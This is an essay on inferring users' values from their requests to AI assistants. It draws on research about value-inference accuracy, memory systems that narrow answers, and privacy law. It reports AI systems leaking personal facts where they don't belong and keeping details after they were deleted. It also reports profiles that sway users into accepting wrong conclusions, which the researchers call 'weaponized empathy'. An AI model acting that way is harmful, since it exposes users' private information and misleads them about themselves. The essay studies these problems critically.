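How often an assistant should ask is itself a preference, and it can vary with the situation. Li and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent act alone at work but wants to approve messages to family. In their four-month simulation, agents did worst on preferences about how to request information and handle several topics at once, choosing correctly 34% to 44% of the time, whichever memory system they used. When the researchers told the agents outright what each user wanted, agents that were supposed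 to ask the user for missing details often chose the right setting, but still asked too few questions and guessed the rest.

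## Can a person's values be inferred from their requests?

A user who says "yes, keep all emails to my manager short" has told the assistant where the preference applies but not why they have it. They may respect other people's time. They may be impatient, or worry about their tone and feel that fewer words leave less to go wrong. Or the manager may simply have a rule. These explanations agree about emails to the manager but not about much else:

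| Why the user wants short emails | A longer email would spare the reader two questions | The assistant offers a slow but careful check of some figures | The user gets a new manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for other people's time | Send the longer one | Yes, if a mistake would cost others time | Still short |
| Impatience | Keep it short | No | Still short |
| Worry about tone | Probably keep it short | Yes | Short, at least at first |
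| The manager's rule | Keep it short | No guidance | Whatever the new manager wants |

A request could come from respect for other people's time, from impatience, or from a manager's rule. Only the first is clearly one of the user's values, because impatience is a trait the user may regret and the rule reflects what the manager wants.

More requests of the same kind don't help the assistant choose among the four explanations. Suppose the explanations are equally likely at first, and each would lead the user to ask for a shorter version of 60% of emails. After fifty requests, each explanation still has a probability of 0.25. Repeated requests were good evidence of a lasting wish only because users without one rarely made them.

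The assistant learns more from a case where the explanations predict different choices. Suppose the user accepts a longer email that spares the reader two questions. If people who respect others' time would do this 90% of the time and everyone else 20%, the probability that the user respects others' time rises from 0.25 to 0.6.

Some explanations fit any behaviour at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a model that AI researchers often use to infer what people want from a choice c:

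P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

One way to model a person's requests is to multiply the expected value of each option to them by how reliably they choose what they want. Reversing the signs of both quantities leaves their product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The model thus predicts the same requests from a user who likes short emails and usually picks what they like as from one who hates short emails and usually picks what they hate. We reject the second explanation because of what we assume about people, and no record of requests can supply those assumptions.

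### What the assistant would be trying to learn

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could aim to follow. They lead to different treatments of Monday's email:

| Aim | What the assistant would write | One of Gabriel's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 100 words, even if the deadline has to go | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
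| Expressed intentions | A short email that still does its job | People can intend things that are misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | The kind of email the user's past choices point to | Many different goals fit the same choices |
| Informed preferences | The email the user would want if they knew how the manager reads | The assistant has to correct what it observes |
| Interests | The email that is best for the user | What is best for one person may wrong another |
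| Values | The email it ought to write, by the user's or society's standards | Someone has to decide whose standards count |

Gabriel uses "values" to mean moral standards, which is narrower than what a person considers important. He favours principles that people with different beliefs could accept, and argues that we can't derive such principles just by studying what people do or already believe. So even an assistant that knew exactly what its user valued would need another basis for deciding when to act on those values.

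Two objections to inferring preferences from people's choices apply directly to an assistant that learns from requests. First, choices give little information about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. Second, preferences can be adaptive, meaning that people lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. For example, a user whose manager ignores everything they write may ask for short emails because they have given up on being heard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

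In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about which desires should move them. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Similarly, an impatient user may ask for one-line answers while wishing they had the patience to read properly. If values are the desires a person endorses, a request is weak evidence of them, because people also make requests based on desires they don't endorse. Critics such as Gary Watson asked why a desire about a desire should carry more authority than the desire itself. The user's wish to be patient, for example, may only reflect someone else's idea of a good worker.

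Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against starting from preferences, because a preference only ranks one option above another, whereas concepts like honesty or helpfulness also describe what is good about an option. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Someone choosing between two drafts might judge each for clarity, warmth and speed, but an assistant told to "make it shorter" learns only the outcome.

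A person who weighs their values against each other may not reach a stable result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between severe poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom, and who may be unable to say which is better. An assistant that assigned this person a fixed trade-off between freedom and security would be inventing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match one person's preferences.

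### Whether there is always something lasting to find

Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s raise a more basic doubt about inferring values from requests. They offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their preference depended on whether they were choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people construct many of their preferences when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

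If the wording of a question also affects what people say they want in emails, an assistant could help produce the preference it records. "Is this too long?" draws attention to length, while "Does this cover everything?" draws attention to completeness. A user could sincerely answer yes to the first and then ask for two more paragraphs after the second. The effect is probably weaker for everyday tasks like writing emails than for unfamiliar bets.

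Unstable preferences don't rule out stable values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's work in support of their own view that people build preferences out of reasons and values. On this reading, the user consistently cares about both brevity and completeness, and the question affects which one gets more weight. Schwartz's survey of values fits this picture, because it measures priorities. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, describe how to score it:

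score for a value = average of the three answers about it − average of all 57 answers

Scores are relative, so a person who rates every value highly gets no high scores. A request for a short email may show that something mattered to the user, but the score depends on how much it mattered compared with 18 other values, most of which have nothing to do with emails.

### How accurately models infer values

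Yun and colleagues tested how much a model could learn about people's values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day behaved like a curious friend and had no instructions to find out about their values. The participants also filled in Schwartz's survey, and a language model then answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats.

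On a scale from 1 to 6, the model's score for a value matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If both sets of scores were random and evenly spread, those figures would be 17% and 44%, so the model did better than chance. A harder test would compare the model with guessing the average person's answers for everyone, which could also beat chance because most people rate kindness highly and power low. The same objection applies to the correlation of about 0.58 between the model's scores and the survey's.

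The researchers also had a model answer questions as if it were the participant. Without knowing how it had produced each answer, participants rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"):

| What the model worked from | Responsibilities of the wealthy | Community or individual freedom | Questions the participants had written |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month of chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
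| The person's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants rated answers based on their chats clearly higher than answers based on random values, but only slightly higher than answers based on 19 numbers from a survey that takes about 20 minutes. Some of the advantage over the survey may come from style, because the chats let the model copy participants' way of writing, and the ratings covered both style and content. When participants compared charts of their values without knowing the source, 75% chose the survey-based chart over the chat-based one.

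Several of the model's mistakes came from assuming that people didn't care about topics they hadn't mentioned. One man rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he hadn't talked about it. Another cared very much about nature, which the model also rated 2. A user who only asks for help with work emails would leave far more topics unmentioned.

A model can at least be allowed to give no rating. *Value Faces* (2026), which studies how people show different values in different relationships, told models to mark a value as having no data if it hadn't come up. Twelve models rated 245 conversations from 1 to 5, and pairs of models differed by 0.84 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random ratings. This agreement doesn't show that the ratings were right, because the models may share the same wrong assumptions.

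Research on inferring personality traits suggests that the kind of conversation matters more than the amount. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model interviewed people to assess their personalities, and its scores correlated with a questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. The paper lists earlier results of 0.25 to 0.40 for models that only read existing text. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about recent experiences, and found that giving the models more text or having them reason step by step didn't make their trait scores more accurate. It measured accuracy against a ten-question survey, which is itself a rough measure. Requests are probably a worse basis for inference than any of these sources, because people make them to get something done.

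People's approval of a profile is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 conclusions that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. The users rated 77.2% as accurate. But people readily accept flattering or general descriptions of themselves. In Yun and colleagues' study, even answers based on random values got middling ratings, partly because they were agreeable and vague. In the personality interviews, people rated the model and the questionnaire as equally accurate, even on traits where the two gave different scores.

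A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study found that the model had treated a single request as an ongoing pattern of behaviour. She wanted to be able to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

When a model has little evidence about a user, it relies on what it expects of people in general. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Even after personal details were removed from the text, the model still made assumptions about who had written it. These assumptions exposed private characteristics of the users who fit them and led the model to attribute the wrong characteristics to the rest. An assistant that infers from "keep it short" that a user is ambitious may be making the same kind of mistake.

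### How a profile narrows what the user sees

A wrong guess about a user's values would do little harm if the assistant never acted on it. Tan and colleagues' benchmark, MemBubble, measures what happens when it acts on preferences. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote an open question for each, in the same category but a different setting. Someone who prefers Python for one kind of program might get a question about a programming language for another. Six models answered every question ten times under each condition, and another model grouped the answers that amounted to the same thing. If pⱼ is the share of answers in group j, then the diversity of the answers is their entropy:

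H = − Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Ten answers that all recommend the same language give 0. Answers split 4, 3, 2 and 1 between four languages give 1.85. The table shows the average change compared with having no memory:

| What the model could draw on | Number of different answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The full chat history | +2% | +2% |
| Whole conversations found by search | −17% | −23% |
| MemoryOS | −17% | −22% |
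| MemoryBank | −29% | −40% |
| A-Mem | −29% | −40% |
| Mem0 | −34% | −47% |

The five memory systems lowered entropy by an average of 34.7% compared with the full history. All ten answers to a question were equivalent for about 34% of questions with a memory system, 9.5% with the full history and 6% with no memory. The full history contains the same preferences, so the loss of variety comes mostly from how memory systems pick them out.

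Users can't easily undo this loss of variety. Asking for diverse answers had little effect by itself. Rewording the question ten times helped, but answers with memory remained less varied than answers without it. Raising the model's randomness setting didn't close the gap, and more reasoning slightly reduced diversity. Longer histories did help: with 100 unrelated conversations in the history, A-Mem reduced the number of different answers per question by 0.54, compared with 1.39 when the history held only the conversation that revealed the preference.

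Tan and colleagues kept only questions that drew varied answers in a trial without memory, so the loss on everyday questions is probably smaller. Some users would also welcome the narrower answers. But a stored value could narrow answers on far more subjects than a stored preference for Python could. Tan and colleagues give the example of a user who once complained about immigration and later asks for local news. The assistant keeps suggesting negative stories about foreigners and leaves out all other local news.

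### A profile that shapes the person it describes

If the user reads those stories and becomes more worried, the profile becomes more accurate because it changed the user. Nobody seems to have followed real users for long enough to measure this effect, and MemBubble can't detect it because it used fixed histories.

There is some evidence that a profile can change how people describe themselves. The man who had rated national security 5 out of 6 read that the model had given it 2 because he didn't really think about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have dropped his own answer because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues take the second view, and report that several other participants noticed themselves being swayed in the same way. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced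 that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them.

A profile can also move to another company. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants into Gemini. Google's demonstration shows a summary of a person that software assembled from passing remarks. Gaertner objects that such a log holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". The company that receives it is even less likely to be able to find the remark behind a claim about the user's values.

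### Information the user never gave

An inference can expose something the user chose not to say. In Monteiro and colleagues' example, Alice asks a model to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. The model could infer her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

Whether that is a problem depends on where the information goes next. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. A diagnosis belongs in a message to a doctor, but not in one to a landlord. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, built ten invented users on this basis, with an average of 147 personal facts and 45 tasks each, such as applying for a bank loan. GPT-5 judged which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate, and the researchers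 kept only clear cases. They then had models write the messages five times each:

| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they didn't belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A small chance of revealing a fact in each message adds up over a conversation. If a model has probability p of revealing it in any one message, the probability of revealing it at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 1% per message becomes 33% after 40 messages. GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one attempt at each. Telling models to protect privacy mostly made them share everything or nothing.

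These are older models, and training can help. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small model's rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. The CIMemories test also has faults. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* did not use it because many labels were missing from the released data and some memories make sense only alongside others. The test also covers facts already in memory, not guesses. An assistant that stored guesses about a user's values would have more to reveal, some of it false.

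#### What the law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation classes this kind of inference as profiling, which it defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including predictions about their preferences, interests or behaviour. People can ask to see the data a company holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have their data erased. Data revealing political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs gets extra protection, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this covers data that reveals them indirectly. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information and gives people the right to correct inaccurate information.

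These rights are easier to apply to a birthday than to a value. No document can prove that "cares about other people's time" is inaccurate, so the user's word is the best evidence. To use these rights, the user also has to know that the entry exists. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial assistants with two invented people and found that the memory users could see contained about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. All five still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything.

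Jarin and colleagues also quote draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, which says that correcting or erasing data may be impossible without retraining the model. This problem concerns information in a model's weights. A company that keeps its conclusions about a user as text has a much easier job, provided that it deletes every copy.

### What an assistant gains from knowing the reason

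Inferring a user's values has risks, but an assistant that doesn't know the reason for a request may follow it in ways the user wouldn't want. Suppose it has five comments to send on a colleague's draft, and a rule that emails should stay under 100 words. It could obey the rule by sending five short emails, but if it knew the user wanted to save people's time, it would send one longer email. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing why people prefer some options, we are unlikely to predict how they would want their preferences to extend to new ones.

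*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) offers evidence that a short description of a person's values can help predict their judgements. A model read examples of a person's past judgements and wrote a description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other judgements. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples. They predicted better than demographic details such as age, but not as well as the examples themselves. But a person can read a description and change it if they disagree, which is hard to do with hundreds of examples.

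An assistant can often apply a request to new cases without inferring a value. If a user asks for short emails because the manager reads everything on his phone, the assistant can store that reason and also avoid attachments and wide tables. The reason is much easier to check than "values efficiency". A more general reason covers more new cases, but the assistant can also get more of them wrong.

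### What each side could accept

People who doubt that requests reveal values could still accept a profile based on what the user has said outright. *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic's study of the values that appear in conversations with Claude, used a similar rule for users, recording only the values they stated explicitly and not those their choices might imply. The study looked for patterns across many conversations, but the same rule would work for an assistant's memory. The assistant would record a user saying "I don't want to waste her time" but would not infer a value from fifty requests for short emails.

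Those who want assistants to understand reasons would find that too strict, since people seldom state their values. They could accept an assistant that asks people about their values instead of guessing. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds its value profiles from 959 Americans' answers to Schwartz's survey. Few people would answer 57 questions to get better emails, but someone who expects to use an assistant for years might. In Yun and colleagues' study, the survey worked almost as well as a month of chats.

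If an assistant infers values, both sides have reason to want each inference linked to the messages behind it, as in the tool that Monteiro and colleagues built for their study. Their participants wanted to correct false conclusions and to restrict who could use true ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their comfort with the conclusions being used at 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act for them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation mattered more than the recipient's trustworthiness. But anonymisation offers little protection inside a personal assistant, which has to know whose values it is acting on.

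Showing people their profile is also an imperfect safeguard, because they may approve a mistake if the explanation for it is convincing. An assistant can reduce that risk by asking "Is there a reason you want this short?" before offering its own guess.
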